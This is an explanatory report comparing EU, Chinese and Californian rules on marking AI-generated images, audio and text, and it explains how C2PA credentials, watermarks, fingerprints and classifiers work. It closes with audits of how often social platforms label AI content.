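| Edit to the photograph | Must the tool's provider mark the result? |
|---|---|
| Remove dust spots and noise, then sharpen | No |
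| Level the horizon and fill the empty corners with new pixels | No |
| Convert the picture to black and white | No |
| Blur the demonstrators' faces | No |
| Delete the background behind the mayor | No, according to the list |
| Remove one person or object | Only if this changes the picture's meaning and substance |
| Darken the sky until the ceremony seems to take place in a storm | Yes, if the change is extreme enough to alter the meaning |
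| Replace the mayor's face with the deputy mayor's | Yes |

In the second row, AI already invents part of the picture, because the camera never recorded those corners. The Commission still exempts filling in pixels to adapt a picture's proportions or make it clearer. The duty begins further down, with the removal of people or objects, and even there it depends on what is removed. Removing a litter bin doesn't misrepresent the event, but removing the demonstrators with the same tool makes a disputed opening look like a celebration.

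The row about the background is the hardest to defend. Deleting the background removes the demonstrators as thoroughly as erasing them one by one. Yet the Commission lists background deletion as an exempt edit, presumably with product photos and portraits in mind. In the mayor's case, the Commission's general test about meaning should override the list, but a provider who relied on the list alone would leave the picture unmarked.

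A series of minor edits could also transform a picture without any one of them being substantial. The exception compares the system's output with the user's input, and a photographer who exports the picture and uploads it again after each edit gives the tool a new input each time. The Commission asks for a case-by-case assessment but does not say whether it should cover one edit or the whole series.

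The provider also cannot make that assessment for each picture, because it has to decide in advance what its software will do. An eraser tool does not detect whether the man it removes was a passer-by or the leader of the protest, so the safest design marks every removal.

The pattern is different for text. Suppose a council press officer writes 150 words explaining why the town will close its swimming pool. The Commission exempts AI tools that correct the spelling or lightly polish the sentences. It also exempts AI translation of the paragraph into French, even though the software chooses every word of the French version, because the officer's message stays the same.

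The press officer then asks for a friendlier version. The European Commission requires marks on rewriting that changes "style, structure and meaning" beyond minor correction. Read literally, this would not cover a rewrite that changes only the tone, since the explanation for the closure remains the same. But a change of style is enough under the general test, which refers to meaning, style *or* intent, so a cautious provider will mark the friendlier version.

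Summaries require a mark without any such qualification. A faithful two-sentence summary of the press officer's paragraph may convey the same message as the original, much as a translation does. The best reason for treating summaries and translations differently is that a summary leaves things out, and choosing what to omit is a judgement about what matters. If the summary dropped the sentence about the cost of repairs, readers could get a different idea of why the pool is closing.

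The translation exemption may also let text written entirely by AI lose its detectable mark without anyone breaking the rules. In a blog post for CREATe, a research centre on copyright and the creative economy, the writer expects the text watermarks used by Google and Anthropic to work poorly when someone heavily rewrites or translates the text. A person could generate a marked article in English and run it through a separate translation tool. The translation tool's provider would not have to mark the translation, because the tool kept the meaning of its input, and the first provider would already have marked its own output. The first provider would be at fault only if a feasible watermark could have survived translation.

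### How the audience returns to the test

The meaning of a picture or text depends on what people understand from it, so deciding whether removing a demonstrator changes a photograph's meaning requires imagining how viewers would understand it before and after. The EU's rule about production therefore requires the provider to make a judgement about perception, although the provider knows less about the eventual audience than the deployer or the platform does.

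Under the editing exception, a provider considers whether AI has changed what the content conveys, whereas a deployer applying the deep fake test considers whether the finished content would falsely appear authentic. If the photographer adds a dragon to the sky above the footbridge, the picture needs a mark because it now shows something new, but it doesn't need a deep fake label because viewers will see at once that the dragon isn't real.

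This judgement is also needed only for edits. When a system generates a whole image from a written prompt, there is no original whose meaning it could preserve, so the duty to disclose applies automatically. This is an advantage over the perception-based standard, which raises questions about the audience for every realistic image.

Phone cameras already use machine learning to reduce noise and adjust colours in ordinary photographs. If lawmakers had required a mark after any use of AI, they would have avoided the judgement, but nearly every phone picture would have carried the same mark as the flooded park in Meishan. People would have learned almost nothing from it.

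### Fixed lists, graded categories and full records

A regulator could reduce the uncertainty by listing the uses of AI that require a mark, regardless of whether the edit changes the meaning. The list might include adding, removing or replacing a person or object, swapping a face, cloning a voice and summarising a text. Software can apply such a list because it registers which function the user selected. Some marks would then appear on pictures with trivial edits, such as the removal of a litter bin. This matters little while marks are invisible, but more once platforms turn them into visible labels, as Meta found with retouched photographs in 2024. A list also handles matters of degree badly, since no obvious point on a brightness slider separates correcting a photograph from making the weather look stormy.

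Graded categories such as "generated", "edited" and "assisted" would give people more information than a yes or no, and they suit the spectrum from raw photographs to synthetic images that Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh describe. They replace one disputed boundary with two, but each mistake does less damage, because calling an assisted picture "edited" is a smaller error than calling it AI-generated. A more serious weakness is that the categories measure how much work AI did, which is a poor guide to how much its contribution matters. The mayor's photograph would count as "edited" whether AI removed a litter bin or changed the mayor's face.

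A third approach is to record every operation and let people judge for themselves. Signed metadata can hold such a history, which the European Commission permits but does not require. The record would help a picture editor check whether anyone removed people from the mayor's photograph. It would be much less useful for the press officer's paragraph, because a history stored in a file is lost when someone copies the words into an email. Full records also raise privacy problems. A record that kept the original image would reveal the demonstrators' blurred faces.

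Few people would read a history of thirty edits, so a platform would have to shorten it and again decide which edits matter. But a platform can see a picture's caption and context, which the maker of an eraser tool cannot. It therefore makes sense to use a fixed list to decide what to mark, to record the type of edit wherever the file can carry it, and to leave judgements about meaning to whoever shows the content to the public.

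### China's measures and California's AI Transparency Act

China's measures require services that generate text, images, audio, video or virtual scenes to put an "implicit label" in the file's metadata. The label records that the content is synthetic, along with the provider's name or code and a reference number for the content.

The visible label is required in fewer cases. It applies to types of service that China's 2022 rules on synthetic media single out because their output may confuse or mislead the public. These include software that imitates human conversation or writing, synthetic voices, face swapping and lifelike virtual scenes, along with any other service that generates information or "markedly" changes it. Because China's regulators considered deception when they chose the categories, nobody has to assess it for each item. Someone must still decide when a change is marked, though,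 which is a version of the EU's problem.

The Chinese measures also apply to people whom the EU rules do not cover. Users who publish AI content online must declare it and use the platform's labelling function. Hobbyists are not exempt, so the man who posted the flooded park in Meishan had to disclose that AI made it. Platforms must check the metadata of uploads and sort items by the strength of the evidence. An item with an AI mark in its metadata counts as confirmed synthetic content. An item without one is classed as possibly synthetic if the user declares it, and as suspected if the platform itself finds traces of AI. A user can ask a provider for a copy without the visible label, but the provider must then keep records of the request for at least six months. The European Commission, by contrast, wants providers to keep the creator's identity out of the marking process.

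California's legislature passed its AI Transparency Act in 2024. A 2025 amendment postponed its start from January 2026 to 2 August 2026, the day the EU's duties began. The act applies to providers whose generative systems are publicly accessible in the state and have more than a million monthly users. These providers must embed a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio that their systems create, but the requirement does not cover text. As far as is feasible, the disclosure must identify the provider, the system and the time of creation, and include a unique identifier. Providers must also give users the option of adding a visible label and offer a free public detection tool. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation.

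The Californian statute has no long lists of exempt edits like the EU's. It focuses on generative systems, so it excludes conventional noise reduction, but whether it covers generative retouching is less clear. From January 2027, the 2025 amendments will require platforms with more than two million monthly users to check uploads for provenance data and show it to users. From 2028, makers of cameras and phones will have to offer buyers a way to embed such data in their own recordings. This will help people prove that a camera made a picture, whereas the usual approach is to label AI content.

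| | EU, Article 50(2) | China | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must mark | Providers of any size | Providers of AI content services | Providers with over a million monthly users |
| Is text covered? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Visible label | Separate duty on deployers | Required for listed types of service | At the user's choice |
| Does the mark name the provider? | Not required | Yes | Yes, as far as feasible |
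| Treatment of edits | Exempt if meaning, style and intent survive | Visible label for services that markedly change information | No detailed threshold |
| Private users | No labelling duty | Must declare AI content they publish | No labelling duty |

### Compliance at the end of the EU's transition

Before the marking duty began, *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (2025), a study of 50 widely used image generators, found adequate watermarking in only a minority of them.

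Large companies then moved at different speeds. Uuk (2026) reported in *The Watermarking Era* that Anthropic explained in August how it would mark text from its Claude models. Some users feared that watermarking would make the writing worse, but experts quoted in the same newsletter rejected that claim. OpenAI did not announce its plans for text until October. Rijo reports that business customers who reach its models through their own software could turn on the watermark immediately, while OpenAI was to start marking ChatGPT's text in the EU within weeks.

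Detection is further behind. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* describes a test of tools from 13 companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and concludes that they need work. The testers chose companies popular enough to fall under California's law, so the results don't cover smaller providers. Some of the 13 had volunteered for the EU's code of practice, while others committed to watermarking only after the laws took effect.

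Text is the weakest point. In *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, OpenAI describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations. It is giving researchers access to its text detector first, although it already offers the public tools for its images and audio. On 2 December, the day the transition ended, Byrne (2026) reported in *Despite the EU AI Act's watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise* that large technology companies were having trouble letting people check whether the companies' tools had written a text. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who worked on text watermarking at OpenAI, told Byrne he was "gratified" by the law but "disappointed" that the public had no effective detection tools.

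Limiting a detector to researchers is hard to reconcile with the European Commission's view that marks do not comply unless a way to detect them is available. A company could argue that a dependable public detector for text isn't yet technically feasible. The figures for edited passages partly support that argument, but they are a better reason to warn users that the results may be unreliable than to withhold the tool.

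The decision will often fall to the AI Office, the European Commission's enforcement body. According to the Commission, the office oversees systems built on a general-purpose model if the same company provides both the model and the system. National authorities oversee most other systems. Companies that haven't signed the code of practice can expect more requests for information. The maximum fine is a fixed sum or a share of turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small and medium-sized firms (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Under the European Union's July amendments, the AI Office can also impose daily penalties until a company complies, and it must publish its decisions on breaches.

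## How a production history is recorded and checked

OpenAI is cautious about its text detector because companies can attach much stronger evidence of origin to a picture than to a paragraph. Providers can write signed metadata into a file, embed a watermark in the content, or keep fingerprints or copies of what their systems produce. If none of these traces is available, checkers have to rely on classifiers.

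### How a file carries its own history

C2PA's standard stores a file's history as a series of signed statements called Content Credentials. C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, describes what would happen if the photographer at the mayor's footbridge took the picture with a camera that supports the standard.

The camera first writes several *assertions*, or statements about the picture, such as details of the camera. One of them contains a *hash*, a short string of characters that software computes from the file's data. Changing a single pixel produces a different hash. The camera then lists the assertions in a *claim* and signs the claim with a private key, a secret number that only the signer holds. Producing the signature requires this key, but anyone can check it with the matching public key. The assertions, claim and signature together form a *manifest*, which the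 camera embeds in the image file.

The photographer later opens the picture in an editing program that supports the standard and uses AI to remove a demonstrator. The program keeps the camera's manifest and adds its own, which identifies the original picture as the "parent" and lists the edits. C2PA recommends creating a new manifest only at significant moments, such as when someone exports the finished picture, so thirty edits may produce a single new manifest.

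The most important field for disclosure records the type of source. Its vocabulary comes from the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which sets technical standards for the news industry. C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non-Synthetic Content* (2026) explains how generators and editing programs should fill in this field.

| Source type | Meaning | Example |
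|---|---|---|
| Trained algorithmic media | A trained model made the whole item | A dragon drawn from a written prompt |
| Composite with trained algorithmic media | Generative AI corrected, enhanced or added to existing material | The mayor's photograph after AI removed a demonstrator |
| Composite synthetic | A mix of elements, at least one of them AI-generated | A montage that includes the dragon |
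| Human edits | A person made the change | The photographer crops the picture by hand |
| Computational capture | A device combined sensor data with an algorithm | An ordinary phone photograph |

The last entry, "computational capture", covers pictures from modern phones, which usually take several exposures and merge them. IPTC added it in September 2024 to separate this merging from edits that a person asks an AI to make. A phone picture can therefore have a complete record without being put in the same category as the flooded park in Meishan.

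The other entries resemble the graded categories "generated", "edited" and "assisted", and like them do not show how much an edit matters. To address this, C2PA lets a program record which region of a picture AI changed, and lets a generator record the prompt and reference images it received, but both records are optional.

Software that checks a file has to read the whole chain of manifests. If a person retouches an AI picture by hand, the newest manifest describes human edits, and the AI origin appears only in an earlier one. A program that showed users only the newest manifest would mislead them about how the picture was made.

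### Whose signature counts

Anyone can create a key and sign a statement that a picture came from a camera. Checking software therefore examines the certificate that accompanies the signature, in which a certification authority vouches for the signer's key. The software treats the signature as trusted if it can trace the certificate to an authority on C2PA's *trust list*.

To get such a certificate, a manufacturer has to put its product through C2PA's conformance programme, according to C2PA's *FAQs*. The certificate also records how much scrutiny the product passed. An interim list for early adopters has taken no new certificates since 1 January 2026, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists*. Software may still accept signatures backed by the interim list if it distinguishes them from those backed by the official one.

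A photograph may need to be checked decades after it was taken, when the signer's certificate has expired. The camera or program can therefore send a hash of the data to a time-stamping authority, which returns a signed record of the time. A checker can later use this record to confirm that the certificate was still valid when the record was made.

The signer is normally a device or a program, because C2PA leaves people's identities out of its core specification to protect their privacy. The European Commission also takes the view that marks should not identify the person behind the content. C2PA extensions can add a name if the photographer wants one.

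### What a valid credential proves

A valid credential shows that a particular signer made certain statements about a file and that nobody has changed the file since. C2PA claims nothing more for it, and states that provenance information alone cannot establish whether the content is true.

If the staged video of drowned women had been filmed on a camera with Content Credentials, it could have carried a valid record showing that the footage came from a real camera and was unaltered. That record would not have revealed that the women were posing.

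The time stamp, however, would have shown that the video was older than the floods. C2PA's guidance for developers describes a similar case, in which a man passes off someone else's old video of civil unrest as new and replaces its credential with his own. A news producer finds the original credential in an online repository, sees the earlier date and rejects the video. A production record can therefore expose recycled footage, which neither disclosure standard covers, if the original had a credential and someone kept a copy of that credential.

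The history can have gaps. If the photographer crops the picture in a program that does not support the standard and then returns to one that does, the next signer implicitly vouches for the crop. Later checks also depend on earlier ones. An editing program checks the original picture's credential when it opens the file and records the result, because the edited version usually doesn't include the original's full data.

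Cryptography protects this system only if the software applies the rules correctly. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, analysed version 2.2 of the specification, several checking programs and an early version of the conformance programme. They found that conforming programs gave inconsistent results for credentials and accepted signatures from certificates known to be compromised. They also showed that alterations could go undetected in the part of the file that the hash leaves out. Some data must be left out because a manifest inside the file cannot contain a hash of itself.

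C2PA describes its conformance requirements as stringent, but Golaszewski and colleagues report that the programme certified products without technical review. Version 2.3 of the specification and Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone include some of the improvements the researchers proposed, so not all of their findings apply to current products. They advise against relying on C2PA yet for high-stakes uses such as journalism or legal evidence. The flaws matter less when a generator accurately labels its own output as AI-made than when a stranger offers a signed photograph as proof of an event.

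### Content Credentials in cameras, phones and platforms

Leica's M11-P became the first consumer camera with Content Credentials in October 2023, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Other camera makers have since added them, Adobe embeds them in its Creative Cloud programs, and image generators attach them to their output. OpenAI formally joined the standard in May 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google’s SynthID*. Version 2.3 of the C2PA standard extended it to live video. C2PA reports more than 6,000 members and affiliates with live applications, but that figure doesn't measure what share of pictures online have a credential.

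Credentials are most likely to be lost during distribution. Browsers and platforms are adding ways to check them, but most upload routes still strip them, as do screenshots. A picture that had a full history when it was taken can therefore reach its audience without one. California's rules for large platforms will address this from January 2027.

### Watermarks in pictures and sound

A watermark is part of the content, so it can survive when the metadata is lost. In a simplified scheme, a program uses a secret key to assign a plus or a minus at random to every pixel in a picture. It then makes each plus pixel one step brighter and each minus pixel one step darker on a 256-step scale, a change too small to notice.

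To check a picture, the detector recreates the pattern from the key. It measures how far each pixel is above or below the picture's average brightness, adds the results for the plus pixels and subtracts those for the minus pixels. These values largely cancel out in an unmarked picture because the pattern is unrelated to the scene, but in a marked picture every pixel adds one extra step to the total.

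Suppose the picture has a million pixels, whose brightness typically differs from the average by 50 steps. Chance alone would move the total by about 50,000 in either direction, while the watermark adds a million, or 20 times as much. In a fragment of 10,000 pixels, chance moves the total by about 5,000 and the watermark adds only 10,000, so detection is no longer certain. Audio also has enough data for this approach, because a recording contains thousands of samples per second.

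Current systems generally use trained neural networks to embed and read the watermark, which makes it more likely to survive compression and resizing. Some systems add the watermark to a finished picture, while others build it in during generation. The second approach helps smaller companies because a product built on another company's model can inherit that model's watermark.

A positive result from a watermark detector shows that the content carries a particular provider's mark. It usually does not show what the AI did, because an invisible watermark has little room for detail. C2PA's guidance describes combining a watermark with a manifest. The watermark holds only an identification number, which software uses to retrieve the full manifest from an online store. C2PA calls these credentials *durable* because the history can be recovered even after a platform has stripped it from the file.

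Google's SynthID has become the most widely shared watermark. In May 2026 Google announced that OpenAI would use it for images and Nvidia for its Cosmos models, and that the Korean company Kakao and the voice company ElevenLabs would also adopt it, according to *Google's SynthID AI watermarking tech is being adopted by OpenAI, Nvidia*. By Google's count, reported in *AI Content Got Too Real* (Geryani, 2026), SynthID had already marked 100 billion images and videos and 60,000 years' worth of audio. The European Broadcasting Union's EBU Spotlight reports that its detector is now widely available in Google's Gemini app, Chrome browser and search engine.

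Checking images in the Gemini app is convenient, but the answer may not rest on the watermark alone. When Google introduced the feature, it said Gemini would look for the watermark and also ["use its own reasoning"](S22) to answer.

Google's *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* describes a feature that can combine evidence from a mark with a guess based on appearance in a single reply. The evidence and the guess deserve very different weight.

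### A watermark for text

A program can watermark an image by changing many pixels too slightly for anyone to notice. Words cannot be changed slightly, so text watermarks influence which words a model generates.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed the best-known early watermarking scheme in 2023. A language model writes one token at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. Before each choice, the software uses a secret key and the preceding text to divide the vocabulary at random into a favoured list and the rest, then raises the probability of the favoured tokens. The division changes at every step, so no particular word becomes suspiciously common. A detector with the key recreates the lists and counts how many tokens in a passage were favoured.

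*An Unforgeable Publicly Verifiable Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the statistic for judging that count:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

T is the number of tokens in the passage, G is the number of those tokens on the favoured list, and γ is the share of the vocabulary on that list. Unmarked text should contain about γT favoured tokens by chance. The denominator is the standard deviation, the typical size of chance variation, so z is the number of standard deviations by which G exceeds γT.

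If the favoured list covers half the vocabulary (γ = 0.5), an unmarked passage of 200 tokens should contain about 100 favoured tokens, with a standard deviation of about 7.1. If a detector finds 128, z is about 4.0. On a normal curve, roughly one unmarked text in 27,000 would score that high.

A passage of 20 tokens with 13 favoured ones has almost the same proportion, 65% against 64%. But the expected count in unmarked text is 10 and the standard deviation is about 2.2, so z is only about 1.3, and unmarked text would often score that high. For z to reach 4, 19 of the 20 tokens would have to be favoured, which would leave the model almost no choice of words.

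The formula also underestimates false alarms in short passages. It relies on the normal curve, which, as *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) points out, is typically assumed for large samples. For 13 favoured tokens out of 20, the curve gives a false alarm rate of 9% in unmarked texts, but counting every possible outcome gives 13%. Even at 200 tokens, *A Resilient and Accessible Distribution-Preserving Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) found more false alarms than the theory predicts.

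The formula also treats tokens as independent, which they are not in real writing. In tests reported in *Flip, Don't Shuffle* (2026), which proposes a faster way to draw up the lists, scores for unmarked AI text departed from the normal curve. Repetition is one likely cause. If a contract repeats a phrase 30 times and the phrase happens to consist of favoured tokens, the detector counts the same coincidence 30 times. A provider therefore cannot rely on the formula alone and has to set its threshold by testing real unmarked text.

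Google's text version of SynthID uses a different method. The model draws several candidates for the next token from its own probabilities, and a secret scoring function chooses among them in a series of knockout rounds. The detector checks whether the tokens in a passage have unusually high scores on average, so it too needs a fairly long passage. OpenAI has adopted SynthID for its images, but its text watermark, like Anthropic's, is separate and much more recent.

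Anyone who holds the key to a word-list watermark can write marked text as well as detect it. A provider that uses such a scheme cannot simply publish the key, so it has to run the detector as a service and decide who may use it.

### Fingerprints and logs

A provider can also recognise its own output without adding anything to it. For pictures and sound, it can store a *fingerprint*, a condensed description that stays similar when someone resizes or compresses the file. This makes fingerprints suitable for finding near copies, unlike hashes, which change completely after the smallest edit and so suit exact checks. For text, the provider can keep a *log* of everything its system has written and search it for a given passage.

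A match shows that the system once produced the same or very similar content, but a person may still have created it. Many people write "The meeting will take place on Monday" without help from a chatbot. If someone pastes in their own essay and asks for corrected commas, the corrected version will also appear in the log, although a person wrote nearly all of it. Near matches between fingerprints can be wrong, so C2PA recommends that a person compare the items before accepting the result.

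Logs intrude on privacy more than the other methods, because the provider has to keep what its users generated, including letters and medical questions. Each provider's logs also cover only its own systems, so a search that finds nothing doesn't rule out that the content came from another company's system.

### Classifiers

Classifiers need no cooperation from the provider. Developers train them on examples of AI-made and other content, and the trained classifier scores new items. Classifiers are therefore the only technique that can work when a generator does not mark its output.

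The reliability of a flag depends on how common AI content is among the items checked. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of AI-made items and wrongly flags 1% of the others. A picture desk runs 10,000 images through it, of which AI made 500, or 5%. The classifier flags 450 of those and 95 of the other 9,500, so about 83% of its 545 flags are right. In a collection with a smaller proportion of AI images, a smaller share of its flags would be right.

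| Share of the 10,000 items that AI made | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| 5% | 450 | 95 | 83% |
| 50% | 4,500 | 50 | 99% |

The same arithmetic applies to OpenAI's text watermark, but its error rate can be trusted further than a classifier's. Unmarked content has no connection with the secret key, so a watermark's false alarms come mainly from chance, and the provider can estimate them in advance. A classifier's 1% comes from a test on particular material. If the picture desk receives heavily compressed phone footage and the classifier wrongly flags 5% of it, the wrong flags in the middle row rise from 95 to 475, and fewer than half of all flags are right. A new generator can also leave traces that differ from those in the training examples.

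The 97.2% score that a tool gave the video of the vanishing Nepali street doesn't mean there is a 97.2% chance that AI made it. Lead Stories was right to look for visible glitches as well.

### What the EU's code asks of providers

*Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) turns these techniques into commitments for companies that sign it. Signatories must use both signed metadata and an invisible watermark for images, audio, video and text inside files such as PDFs, because a single technique usually falls short of the AI Act's four requirements. The metadata commitment does not name a standard, but in IPTC's reading, only C2PA satisfies it.

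Text that travels without a file, such as a chatbot's reply, cannot carry metadata, so a watermark is enough. Text under 200 tokens needs no watermark, and the press officer's 150-word notice about the swimming pool would be close to that limit. Fingerprints and logs are optional and cannot replace the other layers, and signatories that keep them must limit how long they do so. A company may use a single technique if it can prove that the technique performs at least as well as the combination.

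Signatories must also keep existing metadata on files that users upload, as far as feasible, and must forbid users from removing it. Like the March draft, the final code only encourages signatories to record the name of the system, the provider and the type of edit.

Signatories must provide a free tool for checking their own marks. Companies with fewer than a million monthly users may charge people who make very large numbers of requests if the tool is expensive to run, but fact-checkers, journalists, researchers and authorities always have free access. The tool must delete uploaded content immediately after the check. As far as feasible, it must indicate whether a result comes from metadata, a watermark or a classifier, which would stop a company from combining them into one answer. Users can also ask for a signed copy of the result, which a newsroom could keep as evidence.

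Classifiers remain optional because Bontcheva and colleagues did not consider them mature enough to meet the Act's requirements. Companies that offer them may restrict the results to verified experts.

The same restriction is available for text watermarks, so OpenAI has a better defence for withholding its text detector than it would under the European Commission's Guidelines alone. This defence is limited because the exception is temporary and the experts given access must include fact-checkers, media organisations and schools, as well as researchers.

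Signatories must test their marks against ordinary changes such as screenshots, printing and scanning, paraphrasing, and translation into another language and back. The code sets no minimum score for these tests. Signatories use their own benchmarks until the authorities recognise common ones, so two of them could report good results that cannot be compared.

The most practical commitment concerns the number of detectors. A fact-checker who finds a picture with no visible mark currently has to upload it to each company's tool, which is slow and makes a false flag more likely. If ten detectors each wrongly flagged 1% of unmarked items, and their errors were independent, nearly one unmarked item in ten would receive at least one false flag.

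A *signpost* would avoid this. It is a second mark in the content that any software can read, and it only identifies the right detector. The fact-checker's program reads the signpost, sends the picture to that detector and shows the result. Signatories may instead agree on a common way to route queries, build a shared detector or find something equally effective. They have until 2 February 2027 to put one of these solutions into operation.

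The European Commission lists 95 signatories for the providers' part of the code, including Google, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft, Anthropic and Mistral. Signing does not prove compliance, but companies that don't sign have to show national authorities individually that their own measures are adequate. A signpost can direct a fact-checker only to companies that take part, so for a picture from any other generator, the fact-checker would still have to rely on a classifier and visible glitches.

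## Evasion, lost marks and content outside the rules

A picture may lack a mark for several reasons. The law may not have required disclosure, or someone may have ignored a duty to disclose. A platform may have deleted the mark while processing the upload, or a person may have removed it on purpose. A fact-checker can rarely tell which from the picture alone. Each failure needs a different remedy, and some weaken one standard more than the other.

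### Content that nobody has to disclose

The AI Act's marking duty applies to finished AI systems, such as image apps, not to the trained models inside them. Developers of *open-weight* models publish the model itself, so anyone can download it and run it on their own computer. If such a model is not a system by itself, the European Commission treats it as a component and only encourages its developer to build in marking. A company that turns the model into a public app becomes a provider and must mark the output. But when a hobbyist runs the model at home, there may be no provider to add a mark. It is unclear whether the Act would treat the hobbyist as the provider of their own software, and no authority is likely to find out.

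This gap mainly weakens the provenance-based standard, which depends on the generator leaving a trace. The personal-use exclusion weakens the EU's perception-based duty, because private people who post deep fakes on social media do not have to label them. The exclusion does not cover someone who posts on behalf of a company. The number of people who see the post does not affect whether the exclusion applies.

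Exempting private individuals from labelling can have odd results. The European Commission lists a realistic AI video of Holocaust scenes on public social media as a deep fake that does not qualify for the lighter treatment given to artistic works. Yet a private person who posts one does not have to label it, because that person is not a deployer. A television channel that broadcasts a private person's deep fake does not become a deployer either, although media law may require it to add a label.

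A deep fake that a private person makes at home with an open-weight model may have neither a mark nor a label.

A perception-based standard does not require this exclusion. EU lawmakers could have bound private users too, as China's measures do. Defenders of the exclusion can reply that no authority could supervise millions of private accounts, whereas large platforms are few. Platform rules fill some of the gap, but unevenly. In *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) compared the policies of Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in August 2026. All four let users label their own posts, but X did not require it, and Instagram's requirement did not cover still images.

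### When the person who must disclose does not

For years, platforms left disclosure largely to the people who posted. One unlabelled AI video reached more than 3 million people within days, according to The Star's *AI videos have flooded social media. No one was ready* (2025).

Rijsbosch and colleagues collected 10,722 public posts from the four platforms in late August 2026 to measure how often labels are missing. They used search words such as "flood" and "war", and words about AI. Three researchers then checked 500 of the posts against the European Commission's criteria for deep fakes. Among the 400 posts from searches on risky subjects, they found 43 deep fakes, only 14 of which (33%) had a platform label. Deep fakes in the sample had a median of 160,000 views.

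The sample is small, and its keywords favoured risky subjects, so the 33% is not a rate for whole platforms. The figure also doesn't show how many posters broke the law. Some of the 29 unlabelled deep fakes may have come from private people who had no duty to disclose, and others from professionals who ignored their duty. Platforms may also have failed to read marks that would have produced a label.

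Failure to disclose weakens the EU's perception-based duty most, because that duty relies on deployers to declare their own deep fakes. An anonymous account is hard to trace, and the mark in its video is not meant to identify the user. Creators who don't disclose AI use also risk little on most platforms. *Governance of AI-Generated Content*, a 2026 study of platform policies, found that only a few platforms do more than add the missing label to undisclosed AI content.

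Platforms' reports to the EU suggest that labelling is not their usual response to synthetic media. Sekwenz counted about 153 million moderation decisions that platforms filed under "synthetic media" between September 2023 and April 2026. Only about 1.42 million, less than 1%, involved a label, while most removed a post or reduced its visibility. These figures leave out labels that platforms did not report, and they don't show that a platform acted because the content was synthetic. Platforms have sometimes failed to add a label even when it was the obvious response. In May 2026 the Oversight Board (2026), which reviews Meta's content decisions, concluded that Meta should have put a "High risk AI" label on a post that could mislead the public on an important matter.

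Providers also neglect their duties, which weakens the provenance-based standard. *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025), a survey of 50 image generators from before the EU's duties applied, found adequate machine-readable marking in 38% and adequate visible labelling of deep fakes in 8%. In August 2026, after the duties had begun, Indicator checked 13 companies and found no dedicated public detector at seven. Only one company's detector recognised all the images its own tool had made.

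A regulator can correct a provider's failure to mark content more easily than individual users' failure to disclose AI use. Providers are identifiable, and an inspector can generate a picture with a provider's product and check whether it carries a mark.

### Marks that get lost on the way

Several audits have tested whether platforms detect marks on content uploaded in the ordinary way. The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (October 2025) describes a test with one clip from OpenAI's video generator Sora. The newspaper confirmed that the clip carried Content Credentials and posted it with default settings. All eight platforms removed the credentials. Only YouTube disclosed anything, and viewers had to open the video's description to see the words "Altered or synthetic content", which did not mention AI.

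Indicator's *Tech platforms fail to label AI content* reports a much larger test from the same month, with 516 posts of AI images and videos over three weeks. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, an audit from March 2026, covers more than 200 posted images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. Whether an item was labeled depended on the tool, the platform and even the device used to upload it.

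The most recent audit took place on 21 September 2026, after the EU's duties had begun but before the grace period for existing generators ended. Rijsbosch and colleagues asked ten AI tools for realistic pictures and videos of a person walking down a street, posted the 17 resulting files from an empty account and checked for labels 24 hours later.

| Audit | Platforms | Share labelled |
|---|---|---|
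| The Washington Post, October 2025 | Eight, including Facebook, TikTok and YouTube | 1 of 8 uploads |
| Indicator, October 2025 | Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok, YouTube | 169 of 516 posts (33%) |
| Indicator, March 2026 | The same five | LinkedIn and Pinterest 67%, YouTube about 50%, TikTok about a third, Instagram 14% |
| Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 | Instagram, TikTok, X, YouTube | 36 of 59 uploads (61%): Instagram 82%, YouTube 63%, TikTok 59%, X 41% |

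Indicator found higher labelling rates in March than in October on every platform except Instagram, so labelling has probably improved. The September figures are harder to compare with the earlier ones because they come from different generators and a single prompt. Instagram's jump from 14% to 82% may therefore be partly due to the choice of material.

In September, 15 of the 17 files carried a signal that free checking tools could read, so missing marks do not explain most of the missing labels. TikTok labelled neither of the two OpenAI files, although both had signed metadata and a watermark. One likely cause is that companies write and read different formats. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media* (2026) explains that Meta's generator used an ordinary photo metadata field, while Google and OpenAI put the same information inside a C2PA manifest, each following a different version of the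 standard. In the March test, Instagram seemed to check only the photo field and LinkedIn only C2PA. Pinterest checked both but could not interpret Google's version. IPTC recommends that generators use both formats, which would take little work and help immediately.

Rijsbosch and colleagues also downloaded the posts where they could, to see which marks had survived. Most of the metadata was gone, but the signals that Google's and OpenAI's own tools detect largely remained. A fact-check from July 2026 also found a watermark that had survived editing and upload, in a video on X. The video combined an AI-made clip with a real Reuters photograph of a commuter sitting among members of Patriot Front, a white nationalist group. Lead Stories' *Fake Before Patriot Front Video Seems To Show Woman From Reuters Photo* (2026) describes how the fact-checkers cut out the clip, uploaded it to Gemini and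 traced it to Google's AI through its SynthID watermark.

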